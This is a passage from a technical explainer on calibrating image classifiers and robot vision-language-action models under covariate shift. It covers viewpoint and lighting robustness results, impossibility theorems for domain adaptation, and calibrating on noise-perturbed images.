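| Pictures | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue objects, first five guesses | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Real photographs, first guess | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |

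The division into rare and accidental views is rough. Michalkiewicz and colleagues made it by grouping the features into two clusters, and for CLIP the clusters matched a person's judgement in only 69% of cases. In the real photographs, some of the unstable views were also blurred or partly blocked.

More varied training data could help with rare views, such as a mattress seen from the front. In an accidental view, such as a painting seen edge-on, nobody has enough information to name the object, so the best a classifier can do is report low confidence. The nine networks agreed moderately on which views are accidental (an overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly at all on which are rare (0.12), so engineers can't use one list of difficult rare views for every network.

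The features themselves hold some warning. A simple classifier that saw only the features of one picture separated stable from unstable views with an accuracy of 82% to 97% on the catalogue objects and 72% to 77% on the real photographs. (These figures presumably come from balanced samples, since always answering "stable" would be right for 97% of all views.)

Whether a network recognizes an object from a new angle also depends on which views of other objects were in its training data. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* on several datasets. One contains rendered street scenes with five car models shown from five ranges of angle, which gives 25 combinations. They held out five combinations, with each model and each range appearing once among them, and trained networks on different numbers of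 the other 20. They kept the total number of training images fixed, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

Networks trained on more combinations of car and angle did substantially better on the combinations they hadn't seen and somewhat worse on new pictures of the ones they had. Madan and colleagues checked that the improvement was not just because the training angles lay closer to the test angles. A network can thus learn something about side views from one car and apply it to another. The score combines naming the car with estimating the angle, so it doesn't show how much recognition alone improved. All the combinations came from the same small set of cars and angles, and the result does not extend to an angle from which the network has seen no car at all.

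### Robots under all three changes

The clearest comparison of the three changes comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "pick up the butter", and returns movements for a robot arm. Researchers measure how often the arm completes the task, which does not directly measure calibration.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time in a set of simulated household tasks. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it on the spot by 2° to 10°. They changed the colour, direction or highlights of the lighting, or switched the shadows off. For the background, they gave the walls or the work surface new textures. The table shows success rates in percent for six of the ten models tested, and the average for all ten.

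| Model | No change | Camera | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

The camera change hurt all ten models most, though for π0-fast it was only about one point worse than the background change. Of the other two changes, lighting was worse for six models and background for four.

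The ranking depends on the size of each change, and there is no common scale for matching them. Moving a camera by 75° is drastic, while switching off the shadows is mild. New textures are also a limited background change, because the furniture stays in place. A darker room or a different kitchen might have reversed the order for some models.

Some models also had a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the camera change did not move. Without the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under the camera change fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's picture with a black frame, three models that had a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks. The better results in the table are therefore partly due to a view that hardly changed, rather than to the network's robustness.

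Even small camera movements can sharply reduce a robot model's success rate. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on a single view in simulation, where it succeeded in about 65.3% of attempts. Moving the camera by 15° cut this to 6.3%, although the whole scene was still visible. They also trained two models on five camera positions and tested them on a real robot arm. The table gives the success rates in percent when the camera moves around the robot's base by the stated angle. Each figure is based on 300 attempts across five household tasks and three cameras.

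| Model | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

CamVLA addresses a problem that classifiers don't have. A standard robot-control model takes images from the camera but outputs movements relative to the robot's base, so its accuracy depends on how the camera is oriented relative to the base. If the camera moves by 15° and the model still uses the old orientation, a 20 cm reach ends about 5 cm from its target unless the robot corrects it on the way. The model can therefore fail even when it recognises every object. CamVLA predicts the movement relative to the camera, estimates the camera's orientation from the image, and uses that estimate to convert the movement into one relative to the base.

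This helped at every angle, but at 15° both models still lost more than half of their success rate. Either the estimated orientation was wrong or the new view also caused errors in the rest of the network. The robot results suggest that small changes of viewpoint can matter for image classifiers too, but they don't show how much accuracy a classifier would lose.

Training on varied views can restore much of the lost performance when the test views are close to the training views. Fei and colleagues trained one of the OpenVLA-OFT models further on more than 20,000 successful runs with varied conditions. Its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the camera angles in these runs were only 5° from those in the test. Li and colleagues trained π0 in simulation on 13 views, 15° apart, and tested it on views in between, each 5° from the nearest training view. It succeeded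 in only 33.2% of attempts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and π0 had no wrist camera in this test, but they suggest that training on nearby views doesn't guarantee a high success rate.

### Whether combined changes add up

A robot that moves to another room usually meets several changes at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials. In this experiment, the success rate was 57.3% with only the camera changed, 82.1% with only the light changed and 85.75% with only the background changed. The next table compares the results for pairs with two predictions, which take 97.1% as the success rate without any change. The first adds up the percentage points lost to each change. The second assumes that each change removes a fixed share of the successes, whatever else has changed.

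| Pair | Losses added | Fixed shares | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and light | 42.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Camera and background | 46.0 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Light and background | 70.8 | 72.5 | 67.1 |

The robot did worse than either prediction under all three pairs of changes. Fei and colleagues' statistical test shows a clear interaction for the two pairs that include the camera, but the result for light and background could be chance. They attribute the extra loss to features that mix the changes. A simpler explanation may account for part of it, since a robot can rely on familiar surroundings when the angle is new, or on a familiar angle when the surroundings are new, but not when both have changed. In either case, testing each change separately overestimates how well the robot will handle them together. Adding up the separate losses predicts 46% success with a new camera position and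 a new background, but the robot managed 38%.

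## Why a calibration set cannot cover every direction of shift

Tomani and colleagues say that a calibrator needs samples from the shift it has to correct. If a new viewpoint makes a classifier overconfident, for example, the calibration set would need labelled pictures from that viewpoint. They call this requirement challenging because an input with $D$ dimensions can drift in any of $2^D$ directions and to any degree. They therefore fit their calibrators on pictures with random noise added.

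The $2^D$ comes from letting each of the $D$ numbers go either up or down. A picture with two grey pixels has four directions: both pixels get brighter, both get darker, or one gets brighter and the other darker, which can happen in two ways. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and therefore $2^{3072}$ directions, or about $10^{925}$. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Inputs can drift in any of $2^D$ directions, and by any amount.
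2. The gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy differs between directions.
3. A calibration set contains examples from only a tiny share of the directions.
4. So nobody has checked a calibrator fitted on that set against most of the shifts it could meet.

Tomani and colleagues explicitly state only the first premise, but the conclusion needs all three. Even if the conclusion holds, an unchecked calibrator can still be right, depending on how well the gap in one direction predicts the gap in another.

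### What the number of directions measures

The figure of $10^{925}$ depends on how the camera stores the picture. At 64 by 64 pixels it rises to about $10^{3699}$, although the scene is the same. The count also omits changes that affect only some pixels, such as those of a bird, because a sign direction changes every number by the same amount, up or down. The possible directions form a continuum, and counting signs is a convention for picking some of them.

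Shifting each of 5,000 calibration pictures in its own random direction would still not cover every direction of shift. In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, and the calibration shift closest to a new random direction is typically about 86° away from it. To have a sample within 60° of every possible direction, an engineer would need more than $10^{190}$ pictures.

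The first premise is harder to defend, because most of these directions will never occur in a classifier's inputs. A random pattern of signs looks like the static on an old television, and moving a camera or a lamp doesn't produce it. Photographs vary in far fewer ways. Rabanser and colleagues' 32 directions account for roughly 80% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and have $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, sign patterns. This is far fewer than $10^{925}$, but still far more than the number of pictures in any calibration set.

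However, the number of patterns is a poor guide to how many pictures an engineer needs. Suppose the classifier's overconfidence grows in proportion to the shift along each of the 32 directions, and these effects add together. Then 32 numbers describe its overconfidence for all 4.3 billion patterns, and a few thousand labelled pictures could be enough to estimate them. The number of patterns is an obstacle only if overconfidence can change from one pattern to the next without any regularity.

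### Few parameters, many combinations

Natural changes also have far fewer parameters than an image has pixels. A camera's pose, for example, has six. But testing six factors at ten levels each requires a million combinations, and 100 labelled pictures of each would make 100 million pictures. Adding four lighting factors, also at ten levels each, would raise the number of combinations to ten billion.

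Here too, the work shrinks if the effects combine simply. If each factor adds its own amount to the overconfidence, the engineer has to estimate one starting value, plus nine differences for each of the six factors, for a total of 55 numbers. If pairs of factors can also interact, each of the 15 pairs adds 81 numbers, bringing the total to 1,270. Estimating either number of values is feasible. The engineer needs to test all million combinations separately only if the factors interact in groups of every size.

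In the robot experiments of Fei and colleagues, moving the camera and changing the background together reduced task completion by more than the sum of their separate effects, so we can't assume that the effects of different shifts add up. The experiments didn't measure calibration, so they don't show how strongly these factors would interact in a classifier's confidence. An engineer also has to know the factors beforehand, which is possible for the camera's position, but nobody can list all the rooms or kinds of doormat that will appear in a classifier's inputs.

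### What a calibrator has to cover

A better objection to the argument is that a calibrator receives only the logits, and often only the confidence. A calibration set therefore has to cover every confidence level but not every kind of image, provided that the classifier's accuracy at each level is the same on the target data as on the source data.

For example, suppose a classifier is right on 85% of source pictures with confidence 0.9 and on 50% of those with confidence 0.6. Fog lowers its confidence on many pictures from 0.9 to 0.6. If the classifier is also right on half of the foggy pictures with confidence 0.6, a calibrator that maps 0.6 to 0.5 is correct for them, even if the calibration set has no foggy pictures. The calibrator learned this mapping from other difficult pictures with confidence 0.6, such as blurred or dark ones.

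Two shifts can produce the same confidence but different accuracies, so the objection is incomplete. If all shifts worked like this fog, the number of directions in pixel space would not matter.

### Two shifts with the same confidence

Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 to pictures taken under either of two shifts, A and B. It is right on 90% of the pictures under A and on 50% under B. A calibrator that receives only the confidence has to return the same corrected value $q$ for both. Its two errors satisfy

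$$|q - 0.9| + |q - 0.5| \ge 0.4$$

because 0.9 and 0.5 are 0.4 apart. With $q$ = 0.7, the calibrator is 0.2 too low under A and 0.2 too high under B. With $q$ = 0.5, it is right under B and 0.4 too low under A. No value gets both errors below 0.2.

More calibration data don't help here, even if they cover both shifts perfectly. If the calibration set has equal numbers of pictures from A and B, the fitted value is 0.7. A test on the same mixture will show no calibration error, but the calibrator will be off by 0.2 on either shift alone. With 90% of the pictures from A, the fitted value is 0.86, which is nearly right for A and 0.36 too high for B. In use, the inputs often come from one shift at a time, such as a whole night of dark pictures.

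The only solution is to give the calibrator more information about each picture, such as the other logits or the network's internal features. This helps to the extent that the information distinguishes the two shifts. Suppose a detector labels each picture as A or B and is right 75% of the time, regardless of whether the classifier is right. In an equal mixture, the classifier's accuracy is 80% on pictures labeled A and 60% on those labeled B. If the calibrator returns 0.8 and 0.6, its average error falls only from 0.2 to 0.15 under each shift. A detector that is right half the time would leave the error at 0.2.

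Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial example of this kind with three groups of inputs. A model was overconfident on one group, underconfident on another and calibrated on the third. Grouped by confidence alone, its predictions looked almost perfectly calibrated. They then trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, and averaged the errors of neighbouring inputs. The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true calibration gaps. But they point out that the errors still cancel if a representation mixes overconfident and underconfident inputs in the same neighbourhood. The groups were also easy to find in this example because each input had only two dimensions and the 10,000 labelled examples included all three groups.

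### Subtypes missing from the training data

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) give a real example of this problem in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained classifiers to name a broad category, such as "dog" or "fungus", on some subtypes of each category and tested them on others. The right answer for an unfamiliar breed of dog is still "dog", so this is a covariate shift, and the new photographs are as clear as the old ones.

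The next table gives their results for a 50-layer ResNet, in percent. ImageNet-25 has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have two familiar and two new subtypes in each category. iNaturalist's 25 categories are biological orders, and its subtypes are species. The researchers fitted the temperature on other pictures of the familiar subtypes.

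| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new, before scaling | ECE, new, after scaling | ECE, familiar, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 | 60.7 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 1.4 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 | 56.8 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 1.6 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 | 63.6 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

For all five network designs on all four datasets, temperature scaling reduced the ECE on new subtypes by 18% to 57%, but it was still at least six times the ECE on familiar ones. The remaining gaps were between 3.3 and 19.4 percentage points. These are too large to be caused by binning, and before scaling, using bins with equal numbers of predictions barely changed the gaps.

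Vector scaling, a more flexible calibrator that adjusts each class's logit separately, did not solve the problem. It was slightly better than temperature scaling on ImageNet-25, but on Living-17 it left an ECE of 25.3% on new subtypes, compared with 19.6% for temperature scaling.

Su and colleagues also fitted a temperature on the new subtypes, using their labels. This reduced the ECE on those subtypes to between 2% and 5%, so most of the error had come from using the wrong temperature. The new temperature was about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the familiar subtypes, and it raised the ECE on the familiar subtypes to about 10%. Adding new subtypes to the calibration set would not calibrate the model well on both groups. Because the loss that temperature scaling minimises is convex in 1/*T*, a temperature fitted on the combined set lies between the two separate ones, so it would be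 too low for the new subtypes and too high for the familiar ones.

To use the right temperature for each picture, the engineer would need to know which pictures show new subtypes. Low confidence was only a weak sign of this, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.74 on the three datasets drawn from ImageNet and 0.56 on iNaturalist. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar pictures, it caught only 12% to 16% of the new ones on the first three datasets and 6% on iNaturalist. The distance between a picture's features and those of the training categories did not help (AUC 0.45 to 0.47). Su and colleagues attribute this to the training, because a network trained only to label pictures "dog" is not trained to keep breeds apart in its features, so a new breed looks like a familiar one.

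Better features separated new subtypes from familiar ones more clearly. When Su and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the AUC of the feature distance on ImageNet-25 rose from 0.45 to 0.75. Measured before temperature scaling, the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes fell from 19.2 to 12.8 percentage points, but the network was still clearly overconfident on the new ones.

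The study also supports the second premise, that miscalibration differs between directions. Su and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to pictures of familiar subtypes, at strengths that lowered accuracy as much as new subtypes did. On average, the network's confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted pictures and by 9.9 on the new subtypes. On ImageNet-25, where both shifts lowered accuracy by about 30 points, the corruption added roughly 12 points of overconfidence and the new subtypes roughly 20. An engineer who calibrated on corrupted pictures would have corrected too little for the new subtypes.

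Some results, however, are evidence against the idea that each new direction needs its own examples. The network was trained on 117 dog breeds, and its ECE on new breeds was only 2.2%. For big cats, with three subtypes in training, the ECE on new subtypes was 80.6% and accuracy dropped from 96.0% to 5.3%. Across the 25 categories, overconfidence on new subtypes was lower where training had included more subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82. In a separate experiment, the difference in ECE between new and familiar subtypes fell from 30.6 to 22.6 points when the number of subtypes per category was raised from one to four without adding pictures.

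Training on the 117 breeds was enough for the network to handle other breeds, even though the 117 cover a tiny share of all possible changes in pixels. But a more varied training set changes the network itself, while a more varied calibration set can change only the correction. The two-shifts example shows the limits of a single correction.

### Targets that differ only in their labels

A representation that separated every shift from every other would reduce all these difficulties, but it could not distinguish two targets that contain the same pictures and differ only in their labels. The limit of 0.25 that Afrin and Shihab prove for calibration without target labels can be shown with two targets that both consist of the same single input, repeated forever. The prediction for that input is right with probability 1/4 on one target and 3/4 on the other. Any method receives the same source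 data and the same unlabelled target data in both cases, so it returns the same confidence $q$. Since 1/4 and 3/4 are 0.5 apart, $q$ is at least 0.25 away from one of them. If the prediction is always wrong on one target and always right on the other, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.5.

The covariate shift assumption rules out such a pair only for inputs that the source also produces. It doesn't determine the right labels for wholly new inputs.

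Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove a related result about accuracy. They consider methods that learn a classifier from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and examine three assumptions:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier that the method can choose has a low error on both.
- The shift is a covariate shift.

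They prove that the third assumption together with only one of the others does not guarantee successful learning, whatever the method.

Suppose the source contains only front views of cats and dogs, and the target only back views. One rule labels all the pictures correctly, while another labels the front views correctly but swaps "cat" and "dog" on the back views. Whichever rule is true, the shift is a covariate shift and some classifier makes no errors on source or target. The source labels fit both rules, so they can't show which is true. Whatever labels a method gives the back views, at least half of them are wrong under one of the rules. People know that a cat seen from behind is still a cat, but this is an extra assumption that doesn't come from the source data.

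In the other example, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The source contains the even ones, all labelled "cat", and the target contains the odd ones, all labelled "dog". Counting the inputs in each range of numbers shows almost no difference between source and target, but a classifier that splits the numbers at a single threshold can't do well on both. So two distributions can look similar to a limited test even when the source labels are useless on the target.

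The theorem rules out a guarantee under those assumptions, but learning may still succeed on a particular shift. It also concerns the accuracy of a newly learned classifier, whereas Afrin and Shihab's result applies directly to calibration. Ben-David and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target can greatly improve learning on one task and badly harm it on another, even when the two tasks look identical from their inputs.

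Guarantees do exist under stronger assumptions. *A theory of learning from different domains*, another 2010 paper led by Ben-David, gives one. Tian (2024) states it in *Lecture 2* as a bound on the target error by the sum of four terms: the lowest source error of any available classifier, a term that shrinks with more source data, the average difference between the source and target labelling rules, and the total variation distance between the source and target inputs. In the earlier example with 3,072 independent coordinates and a shift of 0.05 in each, this distance is 0.83. The bound therefore allows the error to rise by 83 percentage points even if the labelling rule stays the same, so it is of little use for such a shift.

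Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, give a firmer reason than the number of sign directions why a large input space is hard to cover. They show that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of examples a method needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. For intuition, suppose there are a trillion equally likely inputs. Two samples of 100,000 then have only about a 1% chance of sharing any input, so an engineer who can only check whether inputs are identical can't tell whether the two distributions overlap. Most of the examples a method needs can be unlabelled target inputs, which are cheap to collect. The result is also a worst case, since neighbouring images usually have the same label and a network can use that.

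Mapping the inputs to a shorter representation doesn't remove the need for assumptions either. A common approach trains the features to have the same distribution in the source and the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which this training succeeds completely but the target error can be arbitrarily bad. For instance, the features could place doormats seen from odd angles exactly where they place handkerchiefs from the source. The two distributions would then match, but every one of those doormats would be mislabeled.

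### Predicting accuracy without labels

The same limit applies to estimating the classifier's accuracy on the target, even without trying to improve it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg and colleagues (2022) prove that, without assumptions about the classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine its target accuracy if and only if they determine the target's $p(y \mid x)$. Therefore, no method of predicting accuracy works for every kind of shift. They also show that the same data can imply different errors depending on whether the shift is a covariate shift or a label shift.

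The earlier example of skin spots can be extended to show this. Let the appearance occur in 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. At the family doctor's practice, where 10% of the spots are melanomas, 18% of the spots then have the appearance, and half of those are melanomas. A classifier labels every spot with the appearance "melanoma" and all others "harmless". It is right 90% of the time and gives calibrated confidences of 0.5 and 0.988. At another clinic, 50% of the spots have the appearance. Without labels, this is all the engineers know, and two explanations fit:

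| Explanation | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the appearance means the same as before | 74% | 0.74 | 0 |
| Label shift: half of the spots are now melanomas | 90% | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Accuracy falls under the covariate shift but the confidences stay correct, whereas under the label shift accuracy stays the same and the classifier becomes underconfident. More photographs without diagnoses can't show which shift has happened, but a few dozen biopsies of spots with that appearance could, because half of them would be melanomas under the covariate shift and 90% under the label shift.

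Engineers still predict accuracy from unlabelled images, often usefully. Garg and colleagues' own method finds a confidence threshold on source data and takes the share of target images above it as the predicted accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this and other methods on shifted image datasets, including new photographs, corrupted pictures and unseen subtypes. The paper's own method, which also uses CLIP's predictions, had the lowest average error, at 6.53 percentage points, and the next best had 6.72. With another captioned-image network in place of CLIP, the error was 7.32 points. Natural shifts are evidently more regular than the worst cases in the proofs. But these methods estimate a single accuracy for the whole target, while a calibrator needs the accuracy at each level of confidence.

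### What a few target labels change

The impossibility results no longer apply once the engineer has labels from the target. Afrin and Shihab tested how much a few such labels help, using language models that grade answers in eight kinds of task. They compared a temperature fitted on a different task with one fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. The table also includes a temperature fitted on all seven other tasks. A correction counts as harmful if it makes the Brier score on the new task worse than no correction does.

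| Temperature fitted on | ECE on the new task | Harmful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.393 | – |
| One other task | 0.281 | 13% |
| All seven other tasks | 0.271 | 17% |
| 16 examples from the new task | 0.254 | 9% |

Covering seven tasks instead of one hardly reduced the ECE, as expected if a single temperature can't suit tasks with different gaps. The 16 labels did slightly better than either, but the uncertainty ranges for harm overlap widely. Having only 24 test examples per task also inflates the absolute ECE values. The results may not carry over to images.

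Fitting a new temperature took far fewer labels than proving that an old correction had failed. Afrin and Shihab designed a test that detects such failures and rarely raises a false alarm. In simulations based on their data, the test found none of the harmful corrections with up to 256 labels and only 13% of them with 1,024.

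## Calibrating on deliberately shifted images

Even a few labelled target images can improve a temperature, but engineers often have to calibrate a classifier before any target images exist. They can instead alter the calibration images they have. If the changes don't affect the correct labels, the engineers can reuse those labels to measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered images.

Tomani and colleagues, who made the argument about $2^D$ directions, alter the images with random noise. For each calibration image, they draw one of these directions at random and one of ten noise levels, which determines how far the image moves in that direction. The detailed version of their algorithm differs slightly. It draws a separate number from a normal distribution for every pixel, so both the sign and the size of each change are random, and it uses every image at all ten levels:

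1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the calibration set, and choose ten accuracies at even intervals from chance up to that value.
2. For each of the ten accuracies, adjust the variance of the noise until the classifier's accuracy on the noisy images matches it.
3. Collect the noisy images from all ten levels and keep their true labels.
4. Run the frozen classifier on this set and fit any post-hoc calibrator to the resulting logits and labels.

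For an ImageNet network that correctly classifies 74.5% of ordinary images, the ten accuracies run from 0.1% to 74.5% in steps of about 8 percentage points. The network therefore correctly classifies about 37% of the enlarged calibration set.

### Results on distorted images

Tomani and colleagues tested the method on distortions other than the noise used for calibration. They rotated, moved, sheared and zoomed CIFAR-10 images, and applied effects such as blur, fog and low contrast to ImageNet images. They applied each distortion at ten strengths and computed one ECE over all the resulting images. The table gives the mean ECE over all distortions.

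| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling, ordinary images | Temperature scaling, noisy images | Isotonic regression, ordinary images | Isotonic regression, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
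| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet, Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

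On CIFAR-10, calibrating on noisy images reduced the ECE for every network and both calibrators. The improvement was largest for VGG19, where temperature scaling's ECE fell from 0.158 to 0.053.

The ImageNet results are less uniform. With isotonic regression, ECE fell on all seven networks, for example from 0.142 to 0.037 on ResNet-50. However, isotonic regression fitted on ordinary images had been worse than no correction on six of the seven, so part of this gain only reverses that harm. With temperature scaling, average ECE fell less, from 0.075 to 0.062, and ECE on VGG19 rose from 0.045 to 0.093. VGG19 needed little correction on the distorted images, so the noise presumably made it underconfident.

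Tomani and colleagues tested three more calibrators, which gives 55 combinations of network and calibrator. Calibrating on noisy images instead of ordinary ones made four of them worse. With the best of the five calibrators for each ImageNet network, the ECE is between 0.040 and 0.107 after calibrating on ordinary images and between 0.023 and 0.046 after calibrating on noisy ones. The noise still helps, but by less than in some rows of the table.

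The benefit on ImageNet nearly disappears for some networks when measured by the Brier score. For ResNet-50, the score was 0.644 with temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images, and between 0.643 and 0.646 with the five calibrators fitted on noisy ones. This is consistent with the ECE results, because the Brier score squares its errors and so hardly changes when a gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03.

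Tomani and colleagues also tested a real shift by running a ResNet-50 on the ObjectNet classes that also occur in ImageNet. All five calibrators had a lower ECE when fitted on noisy images, though the paper shows this only in a chart, without the values. The network's confidence that the doormat was a "hanky" was 0.45 after calibration on noisy images, compared with 0.85 after standard calibration. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single network, and ObjectNet changes so many things at once that it is unclear which of them the noise helped with.

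### Whether random noise can stand for a new viewpoint

Tomani and colleagues justify the noise by analogy with the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normally distributed. They reason that a complex real shift combines many random changes, so normally distributed noise can represent a generic shift.

The analogy is weak for images. When the theorem is applied to whole images, the sum keeps the correlations between pixels that the individual changes had. A lamp brightens neighbouring pixels together, so the sum of many lighting changes would too, whereas independent noise in every pixel has no such pattern. A new viewpoint is also usually one large change rather than the sum of many small ones.

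A short calculation shows how little the noise resembles any particular change. Let $v$ be the direction from an image to the same scene seen from a new angle, scaled to length 1, and let $s$ be a random direction whose $D$ entries are each +1 or −1. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(s, v) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{D} s_i v_i$$

The sum has mean 0 and variance $\sum v_i^2 = 1$, so the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size. This is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and 0.0026 for a common ImageNet size, which has 150,528. Noise that moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of 10 typically moves it only 0.18 along the line to the new view, and half of the time in the opposite direction, so adding noise to a front view of a mug doesn't turn it into a view from another angle.

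The method can still work because a calibrator receives only logits. As in the earlier fog example, the classifier only has to be right equally often on noisy and target images with the same logits. An invented example with 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 noisy images shows when the method helps. The last two columns give the corrected confidence from a calibrator that returns the fraction of correct predictions at each raw confidence.

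| Raw confidence | Ordinary images | Noisy images | Fitted on ordinary images | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900, of which 98% right | 50, of which 80% right | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.70 | 100, of which 70% right | 950, of which 40% right | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Suppose the classifier gives confidence 0.70 to some images from a new viewpoint and is right on 45% of them. Fitting on both kinds of image reduces the calibrator's error on these from 0.25 to 0.02, although no calibration image shows the new viewpoint. But if the classifier also gives confidence 0.99 to some of the new images and is right on only 60% of them, the error on those barely changes, from 0.38 to 0.37. The calibrator was fitted on few such confident mistakes because the noise rarely produced them.

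Roschewitz and colleagues point out that a calibrator fitted on randomly altered images can only be as good as the alterations are at capturing the shifts met in use. This example makes their objection more precise by showing that the alterations have to cause about as much overconfidence as the shift does. The experiments with unfamiliar animal breeds showed that corrupted images can cause much less overconfidence than a natural shift that lowers accuracy equally. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the alterations need not look like the shift, since pixel noise improved calibration on rotated and sheared images.

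Calibrating on more realistic distortions can work less well than calibrating on plain noise. When Tomani and colleagues calibrated the CIFAR-10 VGG19 on images with speckle noise, blur, spatter and oversaturated colours, temperature scaling's ECE was 0.102, compared with 0.053 for plain noise. They take this as evidence that plain noise represents shifts in general. The difference may instead come from the strength of the distortions, because they had tuned the plain noise to cover every level of accuracy down to chance.

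### The cost on ordinary images

A calibrator fitted on difficult images can become underconfident on easy ones. Tomani and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on noisy ImageNet images had a much higher ECE on unshifted images than standard temperature scaling, about as high as with no calibration. Isotonic regression mostly avoided this increase, with an ECE on unshifted images comparable to that of standard calibrators.

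They attribute the difference to flexibility. In the invented example, a calibrator with a separate value for each confidence can lower 0.70 to 0.43 and leave 0.99 almost unchanged, so its ECE on ordinary images rises from 0 to only 0.04. Temperature scaling has to use the same temperature for both. With ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine, the temperature that lowers 0.70 to 0.43 also lowers 0.99 to 0.89. The classifier is right on 98% of the ordinary images that originally had 0.99 confidence, so it would be clearly underconfident on most ordinary images, and the ECE would be about 0.11.

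The version of isotonic regression that performed best here can change the predicted class. This had a minor effect on accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy dropped substantially on CIFAR-10 when the calibration set was small. If accuracy must not change, Tomani and colleagues recommend either a variant of isotonic regression that preserves the order of the classes or an extended form of temperature scaling with four parameters.

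### Generated changes of lighting and appearance

Image generators can make calibration images that resemble the target more closely than noise does. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) does this for a camera that estimates another spacecraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Engineers can render any number of images with known poses, but labelled photographs from orbit are very hard to get.

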